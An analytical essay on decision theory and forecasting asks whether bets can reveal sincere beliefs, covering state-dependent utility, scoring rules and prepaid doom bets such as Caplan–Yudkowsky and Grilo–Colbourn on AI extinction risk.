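Clara may not have a single credence. Perhaps she would say only that the chance is between 5% and 30%, and gave 20% because a reporter wanted a number. A ticket that pays $100 if there is an epidemic is then worth between $5 and $30 to her. She would buy it for less than $5 or sell it for more than $30. Her colleague's odds amount to a price of $10, so she can reasonably refuse both to buy and to sell. Gillies notes that stock-market dealers do something similar when they quote one price for buying and another for selling. De Finetti accepted that exact credences are a fiction, but he thought the fiction useful, and harmless as long as people remember that the results are approximate.

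A range as wide as Clara's can cost her money. Suppose one person offers to sell her the ticket for $10 and another later offers to buy it from her for $25. She might refuse each offer on its own, although accepting both would guarantee her a $15 profit. That gives her a good reason to narrow the range if she can, but it doesn't show that she is insincere.

Better odds remove this excuse. If her colleague offers $2,400 against her $100, the bet breaks even at a probability of 4%, which is below her whole range. If she still refuses, it isn't because her credence is imprecise. She should also tell her audience the range, since stating only "20%" suggests she knows more than she does.

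### Whether anyone offered the bet

Sometimes nobody has offered the speaker a bet. For example, a critic may ask why pessimists don't borrow heavily, but not offer to lend them money. A pessimist who carries on with ordinary life is doing something different from turning down a bet with a stake, a date and someone ready to pay.

Even a real offer may not match what the speaker said. Official records might show 95,000 flu deaths while a later study of excess mortality estimates 160,000. Suppose Clara thinks that if the epidemic she fears happened, her colleague would be only 50% likely to agree that she had won. She thinks the epidemic is 20% likely, so she has a 10% chance of being paid, and at his odds the bet is worth nothing to her. She has more reason to worry if he wrote the terms, because he may have noticed a loophole. Caplan's win on the European Union, for example, depended on a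 deadline.

*When Do I Get My Money?* treats settling a bet as a matter of evidence, which has to satisfy more than one person. Naming a data source and a neutral judge in advance therefore removes most of this difficulty. But some claims are beyond any judge. Gillies says that bets can't measure belief in a universal scientific law. A single counterexample could refute such a law, but no amount of evidence would finally prove it, so a believer could lose the bet but never win it. (A pessimist who bets on extinction has a related problem, since he could never spend his winnings.)

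Vagueness is a weaker excuse if Clara can write the terms herself. She said "more than 100,000 people" and "within a year", so she should be able to say whose count she meant. If she won't name one, her colleague has more reason to think she was only expressing alarm than he had when she turned down the bet.

### What refusals and acceptances are worth as evidence

When a bet has a neutral judge, small stakes and very good odds, a sincere person has few reasons to refuse it other than religious, moral or legal objections, a strong dislike of betting, or suspicion of what the other side knows. But a critic usually doesn't know which of these reasons apply, so he can only treat the refusal as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often insincere people refuse such bets than sincere people do.

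Suppose someone offers a bet to 1,000 people who have each made a claim like Clara's. Of these, 700 hold the credence they state, and the other 300 are making expressive statements. Among the sincere people, 90% refuse, for reasons like those above, and among the expressive speakers, 97% refuse.

| Answer | Sincere | Expressive | Total | Share who are sincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 70 | 9 | 79 | 89% |
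| Refuse | 630 | 291 | 921 | 68% |

Before the offer, a critic would have thought each of these people 30% likely to be insincere. A refusal raises that to about 32%. An acceptance is much more informative, because it lowers the figure to about 11%. These refusal rates are invented, but they mean that 92% of people refuse, close to the 95% or more that Caplan reports for his own offers. In an exchange that Carden reproduces, Caplan complains that getting "wrong people" to bet is "like pulling teeth", but in this example it would be almost as hard to get sincere people to bet.

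An acceptance is stronger evidence than a refusal because acceptances are rare and come mostly from sincere people. Sincere people accept more than three times as often as expressive speakers (10% against 3%), while expressive speakers refuse only about 1.08 times as often as sincere people (97% against 90%). The critic should expect no change in his confidence on average, because if he expected a rise or fall, he should have adjusted it before offering the bet. About 8% of answers are acceptances, and each raises his confidence in the speaker's sincerity by 19 percentage points, so each refusal lowers it by less than 2 points.

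Repeating the offer doesn't help much. If the refusals were independent, ten in a row would raise the chance of insincerity from 30% to about 48%. But someone who refuses the first bet for religious reasons will refuse the other nine too, so the later refusals add almost no evidence.

The colleague can learn more from a refusal if he first removes the reasons a sincere person might have for refusing. Suppose Clara often bets on elections, so she has no objection to gambling. Her colleague lets her write the terms, finds a neutral judge, explains his reasoning and offers $9,900 against her $100. At her stated 20%, she would expect to gain $1,900. If 30% of sincere people and 90% of expressive speakers would refuse this offer, her refusal would raise the chance that she is insincere from 30% to 56%. The refusal would be weaker evidence of insincerity if she proposed different terms or publicly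 lowered her estimate, as a sincere person with one of these reasons for refusing could easily do.

However, such generous odds wouldn't expose someone who exaggerates, because accepting them shows only a credence above 1%. If the offer were $450 against her $100, accepting would suggest a credence of at least 18%. But a sincere Clara would give up an expected gain of only $10 by refusing, so her colleague would again learn little if she refused.

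## Why a bet on extinction cannot be collected

Clara's colleague could answer many of her objections by improving the odds, because she expected to be alive after an epidemic to spend her winnings. Better odds make no difference when the bet is on everyone's death. Suppose Nora thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years, and an optimist offers to pay her $9 if it does, in exchange for $1 if it doesn't. She loses a dollar if she is wrong, and she can't collect if she is right because they are both dead. Raising the offer to $9 million would not change this.

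This obstacle applies to every sincere person, whereas risk aversion or a dislike of gambling stops only some of them from betting. Anyone who cares only about the money should refuse Nora's bet, whether or not they believe what they say about AI, so refusing it is not evidence of insincerity.

### The price of a ticket on catastrophe

A catastrophe short of extinction may leave the winner with money she can spend, though perhaps not on much. Let k be the value of a dollar to her after the catastrophe, relative to its value if the catastrophe doesn't happen. If k is 1, a dollar is worth the same to her either way. If k is 0.01, a dollar after the catastrophe is worth what a cent would have been without it, and if k is 0, it is worthless.

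Now suppose an optimist sells Nora a ticket that pays $1 if the catastrophe happens, and she owes him the price, c, when they settle up. If the catastrophe happens, she gains 1 − c dollars, each worth k to her. If it doesn't, she loses c dollars at their full value. Her credence in the catastrophe is p, so she expects to gain pk(1 − c) and to lose (1 − p)c. The most she should pay is the price that makes these equal:

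c = pk / (pk + 1 − p)

In words, she scales down the chance of catastrophe by the value of money after it, then works out what share this makes of the scaled-down chance and the chance of survival together. When k is 1 the price is simply her credence, as in an ordinary bet. With a credence of 50% and a k of 1%, she should pay 0.005 / 0.505, or about 1 cent. When k is 0, she should pay nothing, whatever her credence. (The one exception is someone who is completely certain of extinction. He wouldn't care what he owed at the end, because he would never have to pay it.)

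| Credence in catastrophe | k = 1 | k = 50% | k = 10% | k = 1% | k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1¢ | 0.5¢ | 0.1¢ | 0.01¢ | 0 |
| 10% | 10¢ | 5.3¢ | 1.1¢ | 0.1¢ | 0 |
| 50% | 50¢ | 33¢ | 9.1¢ | 1¢ | 0 |
| 90% | 90¢ | 82¢ | 47¢ | 8.3¢ | 0 |

A price of about 1 cent appears three times in the table, for credences of 1%, 10% and 50%. A critic who knew only that Nora would pay a cent could not tell which of these credences she held.

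The ticket would be worth even less to her if she had to buy it today with money she would otherwise spend before the catastrophe. She would then lose the full value of her stake in both outcomes, so the most she should pay falls to pk, which is half a cent in her case. One possible remedy is for the optimist to pay her first, since money is useful to her before the catastrophe.

An optimist's eagerness to bet against extinction doesn't show that he is confident of survival either. Someone who sells tickets that pay out on extinction keeps the price if the world survives and never has to pay if it doesn't. Even a person who privately thought extinction was 90% likely should be happy to sell them for a cent each.

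### A husband's bet on his wife's operation

Decision theorists knew about this problem long before the debate over p(doom). They call it state-dependent utility, meaning that a dollar can be worth more in one outcome than in another. The economist Robert Aumann raised it in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). Savage, a statistician, had proposed a theory in 1954 that was meant to infer people's probabilities from their choices between bets.

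*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) develops Aumann's example. Mr. Smith's wife is gravely ill and needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. He is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and she wants his honest opinion before deciding, so she asks a decision theorist to find it out by offering him bets. Mr. Smith thinks the operation is 50% likely to fail, but if his wife died, he would be too devastated for any amount of money to matter to him. He therefore won't stake anything on failure, and someone using Savage's method would conclude that he thinks failure is impossible. His wife might then agree to the operation because she mistook his refusal to bet for confidence that it would succeed.

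If Mr. Smith would merely be downhearted and enjoy everything half as much, k is 50%. He would pay up to 33 cents for a ticket on failure, and Savage's method would give him a credence of one in three. Baccelli points out that the devastated husband and the downhearted one both satisfy all of Savage's conditions for consistent choice. The decision theorist therefore could not tell from their bets that the method had given the wrong credence.

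Other reactions would at least give him a warning. Suppose his wife's death would make Mr. Smith more cautious, so that he would then value money by its square root. He gives her death a 50% chance, and he gives a 10% chance to another event that can happen only if she lives. For a prize of $100, he would rather bet on the other event, because that bet is worth 10 to him and a bet on her death only 5. For a prize of $9, he would rather bet on her death, by 1.5 to 0.9. He would seem to have changed his mind about which event is more likely, when only the prize has changed. If her death would make him give up worldly goods and find money a burden, he would even prefer a ticket on an impossible event to a ticket on her death.

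Baccelli also imagines a political expert who expects a certain candidate to win but thinks his victory would be an irreversible disaster. If he won, she would be alive to collect on a bet, and the other bettor could easily pay her. But she doesn't care about money in that outcome, so her bets don't show what she expects. An AI pessimist might feel the same way about a catastrophe that she expected to survive.

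Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, gives the general proof. If we multiply the probability of each outcome by any positive number, divide the value of money in that outcome by the same number, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, the person's choices all stay the same. Karni concludes that it is "untestable" whether Savage's probabilities are the person's actual beliefs. The three prices of about a cent in the table are an example.

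An observer can assume that a dollar keeps its value whatever happens, but a person's bets can't show whether that is true. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) gives an example based on work by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane in 1990. Suppose a pound will be worth $2 if a certain law passes and $1 if it fails. A woman who is indifferent between receiving a dollar if the law passes and a dollar if it fails seems to give it a 50% chance of passing. But she would value a pound on the law's passing twice as highly as a pound on its failing, so if the observer assumes that pounds keep their value instead, she seems to give it a 67% chance.

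Small stakes largely deal with risk aversion, but they don't solve the problem either. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, studied three ways of eliciting a probability with money: lotteries, promissory notes and scoring rules. As the payments shrink towards zero, the elicited probability approaches the person's credence, but only if she has no other stake in the event. For example, suppose Nora will have $200,000 if there is no catastrophe but only $50,000 if there is one, and that she values each doubling of her wealth equally. An extra dollar is worth four times as much to her after the catastrophe. With a credence of 10%, she should pay about 31 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the catastrophe happens, and making the ticket smaller won't change the proportion.

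In his earlier article, Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs evidence beyond people's choices, such as what they would prefer in hypothetical situations. The decision theorist Robert Nau goes further and thinks true probabilities can come only from what people say. This is awkward for critics who distrust what pessimists say and propose a bet instead. To work out Nora's credence from the price she would pay, they need to know k, and the obvious way to find out is to ask her.

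The economist Jacques Drèze held that choices can reveal a belief when the person can influence the event. Mr. Smith might turn down every bet on his wife's death and still pay for a better surgeon. In a later article, Baccelli argues that there are other ways to identify beliefs from choices, but concedes that the methods he examines make little progress when money is worthless in one of the outcomes, as it is after extinction.

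An observer can still infer a minimum credence from a purchase. If Nora pays 10 cents for the ticket, and a dollar would be worth no more to her after the catastrophe than before, her credence is at least 10%. If she pays nothing, the observer can't infer a maximum, because a dollar may be worth much less to her afterward.

### Forecasters who go unpaid after a catastrophe

The same problem affects forecasters who are trying to earn money or a reputation. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) gives the example of a manager who asks an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt by the end of next quarter, and promises to reward her then if her forecast is accurate. She gets nothing if the firm goes bankrupt, so she should report a probability of zero whatever she believes. Lehmann thinks a policymaker who asked experts about a catastrophic pandemic would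 have the same problem.

Organisers usually encourage honesty with a proper scoring rule, a payment formula that gives a forecaster the highest expected payment when she reports her actual credence. Meteorologists developed these rules in the 1950s, according to *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021). One such rule pays 1 − (y − x)² of the prize, where y is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the full prize is $100 and the forecaster's credence is 20%.

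| Report | Payment if it doesn't happen | Payment if it happens | Expected payment | Expected payment if a catastrophe cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $96 | $36 | $84 | $76.80 |
| 0% | $100 | $0 | $80 | $80 |

The forecaster normally expects to lose $4 by reporting zero, but she expects to gain $3.20 if a catastrophe would prevent her from collecting. If money would keep a fraction k of its value after a catastrophe, and her credence is p, her best report is the ticket formula, pk / (pk + 1 − p). A forecaster with a credence of 50% who expects money to keep 1% of its value should therefore report about 1%.

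Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still works if the organiser checks only a random selection of forecasts, because this reduces a forecaster's expected payment in the same proportion whatever happens. But a catastrophe cancels the payment in only one of the two outcomes, so the rule no longer rewards honest forecasts.

Contests with a single prize also distort forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues describe two forecasters who give an event 80% and 90%. If both report honestly, the one who believes 80% wins only if the event doesn't happen. If she instead reports a number above 90%, she wins if it does happen, which raises her chance of winning from 20% to 80%. In a contest on extinction, the forecaster who reports the lowest probability wins if humanity survives, and if it doesn't, nobody can award the prize. These incentives could explain why a forecaster would understate the risk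 from AI, but not why anyone would exaggerate it.

### What a market price on extinction would measure

A prediction market sells tickets like Nora's to anyone. The price is usually informative because a trader who thinks it is too low can profit by buying. But if a ticket pays out only after extinction, its payout gives nobody a reason to buy it. The price should therefore be close to zero whether traders all think extinction has a 30% chance or a 0.01% chance, so a low price is not evidence that nobody with money at stake believes in doom.

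A higher price wouldn't be much more informative. A trader might pay 3 cents for a ticket because he hopes to sell it for 5 cents after alarming news. He is predicting what other traders will do, and whoever holds the ticket last gains nothing whether or not extinction happens. People may also buy tickets for fun or to make a point, and few sellers will want to tie up their money for decades to correct the price.

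Asking traders individually what they would pay may not reveal their credences, even for an event they would survive. Kadane and colleagues found particularly extreme distortions in an example with a market in equilibrium. Such a distortion can arise when a cautious trader who can buy tickets at 20 cents keeps buying until one more is worth exactly 20 cents to her. If then asked what she would pay for another, she will say 20 cents, even if her credence in the event is 40%.

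### Catastrophes that leave someone to pay

Whether a bet on AI catastrophe makes sense depends on which catastrophe the two sides mean. If they mean extinction, the person who bets on it can't collect even if she is right. Naming a charity or her children as the beneficiary wouldn't help, because nobody would be left to receive the money.

After a collapse with survivors, k is roughly the chance that Nora is alive, times the chance that the optimist pays her, times the relative value of a dollar to her. Suppose AI kills a tenth of humanity. Nora might have a 90% chance of surviving and then an 80% chance of being paid, and a dollar might be worth one and a half times as much to her because she is poorer. k is then 1.08, so she would pay a price close to her credence. If a disaster killed nine people in ten and destroyed the banks, her chance of surviving would be 10%, and her chance of being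 paid might be 5%. Even if a dollar kept its full value, k would be 0.005. A stake in food or fuel might be worth more to her than dollars, but she would still have to survive and find the optimist.

When k is above 1, the bet works like insurance, and the price overstates the buyer's credence. A person with a credence of 10% and a k of 3 should pay up to 25 cents for the ticket, and an observer who read that price as her credence would put it at 25%.

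Permanent loss of control over AI, with people still alive, is harder to price. If the AI systems left banks and courts running, k could be close to 1. If they abolished private property or gave people everything they wanted, k could be close to zero. The two sides might also disagree about who had won. A judge could confirm that AI systems had taken over a government, but not that the takeover was permanent, because people might regain control after the date of the bet.

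Many forecasts, including Shlegeris's 20%, combine several of these outcomes. Suppose half of his 20% covers extinction and the other half covers disasters after which k is 80%. The average k is then 40%, so he should pay about 9 cents for a ticket on the whole forecast. But he could also bet only on disasters that people would survive, and "we'd all be dead" would not be a reason to refuse that bet.

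### Scoring forecasts without waiting for the outcome

Another approach is to pay forecasters before anyone knows what will happen, based on how their answers compare with other people's. Money paid this early is equally useful to an optimist and a pessimist, so k no longer matters. Lehmann reviews more than 25 such methods. The simplest rewards people for giving the same answer. Von Ahn and Dabbish used it in a computer game in which two players label the same picture and score if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type "lynx", because her partner probably won't know the species. The game therefore rewards her for guessing the common answer and withholding her special knowledge.

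In 2021, Karger and colleagues proposed a more sophisticated version called reciprocal scoring. As Lehmann describes it, the organisers randomly divide forecasters into groups and reward each group's members according to how close their median forecast is to that of a reference group. The hope is that the best way to predict a well-informed group's median is to become well informed.

In a randomised trial, Karger and colleagues gave ten forecasting tasks to 1,284 people recruited online. They told some participants that the way to earn the most was to predict the forecasts of a team of superforecasters. These participants were significantly more accurate than those who were not rewarded for accuracy. A second study used the method to estimate how different policies would affect deaths from COVID-19.

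Lehmann calls these results very promising, but notes that participants in the trial were predicting the answers of a separate team of experts, the superforecasters, instead of each other's. They may have assumed that the superforecasters would be close to the truth. He also reports that when Atanasov and colleagues tested a related method on unlikely events, it improved accuracy about as much as scoring against real outcomes did. Across the whole field, though, he finds the evidence too sparse and weak to recommend these methods yet.

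Even if reciprocal scoring makes forecasts more accurate, it is a poor test of sincerity. Suppose it pays Nora $100, minus $1 for every percentage point between her forecast of extinction and the superforecasters' median. She expects that median to be 1% but, even after taking that into account, believes the risk is 50%. She would earn $51 by answering 50% and $100 by answering 1%. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million but expects the same median would also earn the most by answering 1%. Nora's best-paid answer would match her own belief only if she expected the superforecasters to share it.

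Choosing a reference group that agrees with her wouldn't help. Suppose the organisers divided the members of a protest movement into two groups, and everyone expected the other group to say 90%. They would all earn the full reward by saying 90%, even if none of them believed it.

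## Paying the pessimist first

Reciprocal scoring pays Nora early, but only for guessing what other people think. A prepaid bet also pays her early, but whether she keeps the money depends on whether the catastrophe happens. The optimist gives her money now, and she repays it with a premium if the world is still here on an agreed date. If she is right, she can spend the money before the end and never repays it.

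Jones (2012), writing on Econlib, called this an "uninsurance policy". Someone with ordinary insurance pays premiums first and collects after a disaster, whereas Jones's pessimist collects first and pays only if there is no disaster. In his example, someone who expects American government bonds to be worthless in 12 years takes $1 from a person who disagrees and promises to pay back $2 if she is wrong, or perhaps $4 if she has no collateral. Doubling the money over 12 years is a return of about 6% a year, so an optimist who is sure of being repaid would see the deal as much like any other investment. Jones thinks a confident pessimist who turns it down is passing up free money. A discussion of his post on the forum LessWrong, *[link] Betting on bad futures* (2012), puts the idea more simply: people who think the world will end soon should take out loans, and people who disagree should make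 them.

### The break-even probability

How pessimistic Nora has to be depends on how much she must repay, how long she can keep the money and what she could otherwise earn on it.

Suppose the optimist pays her $1 today, and she owes him R dollars in T years if people are still alive. R is the repayment multiple, in today's prices. Nora normally puts spare money into savings that earn r a year above inflation, so she counts $1 today as worth (1 + r)^T dollars on the settlement date. If her credence in extinction by then is p, she expects to repay (1 − p)R. She breaks even when these two amounts are equal:

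(1 − p)R = (1 + r)^T

Solving for p gives her break-even probability:

p* = 1 − (1 + r)^T / R

Suppose she must repay double after ten years and her savings earn 5% a year. A dollar of savings would grow to $1.63, so p* is 1 − 1.63/2, or about 19%. The formula assumes that she spends the optimist's dollar while it is still useful to her. It also values that dollar by what her savings would earn, whether or not she would live to enjoy them.

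The same equation gives the largest repayment she should promise at each credence. The table shows these repayments for $100 paid now, with savings that earn 5%.

| Credence in extinction by the date | Most she should repay after 4 years | Most she should repay after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $123 (5.3% a year) | $165 (5.1% a year) |
| 10% | $135 (7.8% a year) | $181 (6.1% a year) |
| 50% | $243 (25% a year) | $326 (12.5% a year) |
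| 90% | $1,216 (87% a year) | $1,629 (32% a year) |

Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance within a decade, as Hubinger roughly does, should pay only about one percentage point a year more than her savings earn. Banks often charge borrowers a bigger margin than that. If a critic asked her to double his money in ten years, she should refuse, and so should someone who thought the risk was one in a million. The test works much better for people who are nearly certain of extinction and expect it soon. Someone 90% sure that the world will end within four years should be willing to promise 12 times what she receives.

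### Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017

In January 2017 Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky has to pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless uncontrolled AI ends the world before 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky wrote the terms, which Caplan (2017) published. Under these terms, the world has not ended if any biological humans are "running around on the surface of the Earth", so Yudkowsky would owe the money even if AI had killed all but a few thousand people. Caplan also wins if someone deliberately ends the world with an AI they control.

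Doubling the money in 13 years is a return of about 5.5% a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky's savings earned 2% above inflation, his break-even probability of doom would be about 35%. If they earned 5%, it would be only about 6%. How pessimistic he must be for the bet to make sense therefore depends heavily on the interest rate. Caplan described it as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, because at that rate he could double his money without Yudkowsky. He thought such high rates very unlikely, though far more likely than the end of the world. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) supports his view of interest rates, since it found no real rate above 5% in its historical data.

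Yudkowsky explained in a comment on the post that the bet had begun as a joke. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one that the program AlphaGo would not beat the Go champion Lee Sedol and one that Donald Trump would not become president. Caplan had won every bet he had made. Yudkowsky decided to exploit both his own bad luck and Caplan's good luck by betting that AI would destroy the world. The terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world not to be destroyed. Yudkowsky warned readers that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance", but added that they might draw conclusions from the favour he chose, since survival until 2030 seemed the most he could reasonably ask for from Caplan's luck.

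Yudkowsky had made a smaller bet in 2008. In the comments on his *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, a reader predicted that someone would build a superintelligent AI without taking any care to make it friendly, and that the world would survive. Yudkowsky asked whether the reader expected money to be worth anything by then. If so, he offered to take $10 immediately and pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if the prediction came true. A commenter on Caplan's post says he paid the $10.

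These odds are much worse for the pessimist. If the debt fell due after 20 years and Yudkowsky's savings earned 5% a year, his $10 would have grown to about $27, so he should have accepted only if he gave the reader's prediction less than a 2.7% chance. But he owes nothing if nobody builds such an AI, so someone who thought superintelligence was impossible could have taken his side just as willingly.

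### Two bets with Greg Colbourn

In 2024 Vasco Grilo made a much larger bet. Grilo belongs to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where their money does the most good. He had given 78% of his donations to a fund that mainly supports work on AI safety, but had come to think that animal welfare was a better cause. To raise more money for it, he looked for someone very worried about AI to bet against. He settled on Greg Colbourn, who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any mental task a person can) within five years and thought there was about a 90% chance it would bring doom.

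*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes the agreement. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, he must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, in January 2028. Grilo can have the money sent to an organisation of his choice, and he preferred The Humane League, an animal charity. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year. Even allowing for some chance that Colbourn wouldn't pay, he expected the bet to add about $8,700 to his donations, enough to improve 71,500 years of chickens' lives.

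Colbourn pays about 21% a year above inflation for the money. With savings that earn 5%, he breaks even if the chance of doom before he has to repay is about 40%. In the comments he put that chance at 50%, which is slightly above break-even. His 90% figure isn't comparable, because it assumes that AGI has arrived.

The third bet resembles the first. According to Bet On It, Caplan paid Colbourn $250 in 2026, and Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. Only Yudkowsky had tried to make this bet with Caplan before. Caplan says the terms are the same as in 2017 but a much better deal for him, because he will double his money in less than four years. He argues that pessimists should take the opposite view, since AI has advanced faster than most people expected.

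| Bet | Paid now | Owed if people survive | Return to the optimist | p* if savings earn 2% | p* if savings earn 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 in 2030 | 5.5% a year | 35% | 6% |
| Grilo–Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 in 2028 | 21% a year | 46% | 40% |
| Caplan–Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 in 2030 | at least 19% a year | 46% | about 40% |

Faster progress makes up for the shorter loan only if it has raised the risk a great deal. With savings that earn 5%, the 2017 terms were worth taking for anyone who put the risk of extinction above roughly 0.5% a year. The 2026 terms are worth taking only above about 12% a year. If the risk is spread evenly over time, Hubinger's figure implies only about 4% for the whole four years, so someone with his credence should turn Caplan down. It isn't surprising that few pessimists have asked for the same bet.

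### Every debt lapses at extinction

The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment on Caplan's 2017 post how the bet differed from any other loan, since he wouldn't have to pay back his mortgage either if the world ended. He saw value in two prominent intellectuals going on record with their predictions, but wrote that without the public debate "it's really just a loan".

Suppose that in 2017 Nora wanted an extra $100 to spend before the world ended. Her savings earned 2% above inflation, a bank would lend to her at 4% above inflation, and Caplan offered her the same terms as Yudkowsky.

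| Source of the $100 | Cost in 2030 if people survive | Cost if everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Her savings | $129 | nothing |
| The bank loan | $167 | nothing |
| The prepaid bet | $200 | nothing |

She should use her savings first and then the bank, and go to Caplan only when both have run out. This order is right whether she thinks extinction is 1% or 99% likely, because all three debts disappear if everyone dies. Her credence affects how much money she should want to spend early, but not where she should get it.

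The formula for p* gave a different answer because it treated her savings as if she were certain to live to use them. In fact they would be as useless to her after extinction as Caplan's claim on her would be to him. If she allows for this, the $1 she would otherwise save is worth only (1 − p)(1 + r)^T to her, and she breaks even when

(1 − p)R = (1 − p)(1 + r)^T

The two (1 − p) terms cancel. Nora should take the bet only if R is smaller than (1 + r)^T, that is, if Caplan charges less than her savings earn. He charges more, so she should refuse even if she sincerely believes what she says about AI.

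Her credence matters again if she has no savings and can't get a cheaper loan, because the bet is then her only source of extra money. The original formula works for her if r stands for her own impatience, the annual premium she would pay to have money now if she were certain to survive. But an observer can't look that rate up, and it may have nothing to do with AI. Someone who was paying 25% above inflation on a credit card should have readily accepted Colbourn's terms even if she had no opinion about AI risk.

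Some commenters on Jones's post noticed the problem in 2012. One pointed out that a person who can write an uninsurance policy only up to her net worth could spend her net worth instead. Another thought long-term debt would work better than a special contract because the markets for it are so large. A homeowner could take out a mortgage, spend the money, and still live in the house until the apocalypse.

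Yudkowsky was persuaded too. He had once proposed a similar bet, and Hanson had objected that its price would only reflect ordinary interest rates. In *[link] Betting on bad futures* Yudkowsky calls this objection "a bit knockdown" and says he should have admitted his mistake sooner. He took Caplan's $100 less than five years later, which fits his description of that bet as a joke.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Grilo's post, claimed that betting on doom "can’t possibly be good for you" unless you plan to spend all your money before the debt falls due, or are really betting on high investment returns. Another commenter reports that Yudkowsky had told Colbourn there is no obvious financial gain if you lock away the money you will have to repay. Under the 2017 terms, with savings that earn 5%, Nora would have to set aside $106 today to be sure of having $200 in 2030. Caplan pays her only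 $100, so she would be $6 worse off before she had bought anything. She can enjoy the money only if she spends it and plans to repay out of later income.

Stein-Perlman thought Colbourn had made a bad bet even given Colbourn's own beliefs. Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and paid back about €15,000 in four years, even at a high interest rate. Stein-Perlman wrote that the proper market for such a bet was the market for four-year personal loans.

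Grilo replied that a pessimist who finds a cheaper loan should take it. If the bet would be better than nothing for her, Grilo said, she should keep borrowing until the next loan costs as much as the bet, and then take the bet too. That is sound advice for someone who wants as much money as possible now. But the challenge then becomes a question about how much she borrows, which her refusal of the bet doesn't help answer.

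### Why Colbourn bet anyway

Colbourn's first reply to Stein-Perlman was that banks wouldn't lend to him. He owned a house that he rented out and had considerable investments, but he had no stable income and had already failed to get a mortgage. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, with no guarantee that the rate would stay below 15%.

Even those loans were cheaper than the bet. Over the 3.67 years Grilo used in his calculations, €10,000 grows to about €14,200 at 10% and €16,700 at 15%. Colbourn promised Grilo €20,000 plus inflation. A crypto loan did carry a risk, since Colbourn would have had to pledge coins that he could lose. Stein-Perlman also suggested that an investor could in effect borrow cheaply by selling half his investments and using a broker's loan to keep the same market exposure with the other half. Colbourn answered that a 50% fall in prices could then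 force him to sell.

He could have sold investments to pay for the donation, but he expected them to more than double by the end of 2027 if the world survived. He wrote that this would take only one of ten start-ups doing very well, or crypto doubling in price again. Given those expectations, the bet was cheap. If he kept €10,000 invested, used Grilo's money for the donation and saw his investments treble, he would have €30,000 from which to pay the €20,000 he owed. He would come out ahead because the world survived, whatever his p(doom) was.

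His second reply was that the bet was good for him mainly because it helped make doom less likely, and that a given sum would do PauseAI far more good now than twice as much in 2028. This is a good reason to want money early, but not to get it from Grilo instead of a cheaper lender. It also doesn't require believing that the risk of doom is high. Someone who thought the risk was 5%, but that the next three years were the only chance to reduce it, might value early money just as much.

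Publicity sets the bet apart from a loan. Colbourn called signalling his major motivation and said he wanted to put his money where his mouth was. He would count it as a win if the attention persuaded even one more person to take the risk as seriously as he did. He had offered to bet as much as $250,000, and he thought a smaller sum would have less impact because Caplan and Yudkowsky had already bet $100. A commenter agreed that a loan, however cheap, would have done much less to advertise his views.

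Colbourn cared who took the other side for the same reason. He had hoped to bet against an "e/acc", or effective accelerationist, someone who wants AI built as fast as possible. He thought it was less impressive to bet against somebody who already took the risk seriously. After Grilo's post went up, several effective altruists offered to take the same side as Grilo, for sums from $100 to six figures. With so many competing lenders, Colbourn could probably have bargained for a lower repayment. In 2026 he found a more suitable opponent in Caplan, who scoffs at the idea of extinction by AI and writes about his bets on a popular blog, though that bet was far smaller than the one with Grilo.

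One commenter thought it slightly bad for people to make bets that lose money on average, present them as statements of belief, and hope to recover the loss in publicity for their cause. As a worse example, the commenter cited the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan's 2023 bet that Bitcoin would reach $1 million within 90 days, which Srinivasan conceded early. Another reader complained that using bets this way makes it harder to tell from them what people really think. Colbourn denied that he was losing money on average. He thought there was a 50% chance he would never have to repay, and he expected his investments to do well.

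### How much pessimism an acceptance implies

Colbourn's acceptance of the bet would show that his credence in extinction by the end of 2027 was at least 40% if he had no cheaper source of money, if 5% is the right rate for comparing money now with money later, and if he wanted only the €10,000.

If the publicity was worth €3,000 to him, he effectively received €13,000, and his break-even probability fell to 22%. If it was worth more than about €6,700, the bet would have been a good one even for someone certain of surviving. A campaigner might easily value a widely read post at that much, especially if he would otherwise pay for advertising.

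The bet is still some evidence that Colbourn means what he says. On the same assumptions, and without any publicity, someone who gives extinction a 50% chance expects to gain about €1,600, whereas someone who gives it no chance expects to lose about €6,700. Sincere pessimists should therefore accept such terms more often than people who are exaggerating. Economists call such an act a costly signal if it would be too expensive for anyone who didn't hold the belief. Colbourn's bet may have been too expensive for most insincere people, but not for a determined activist with millions in assets or great faith in crypto.

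Yudkowsky's bet was cheap. If savings earned 5%, even someone who didn't expect the world to end should have accepted it for more than $6 worth of fun or attention. At 2%, the figure is about $55. Silas Barta, a commenter on Caplan's post, mocked the idea that people could show their sincerity about the most important issues of the day by betting sums that were trivial next to their incomes. The same complaint applies to Colbourn, who risked only a few hundred dollars in his bet with Caplan.

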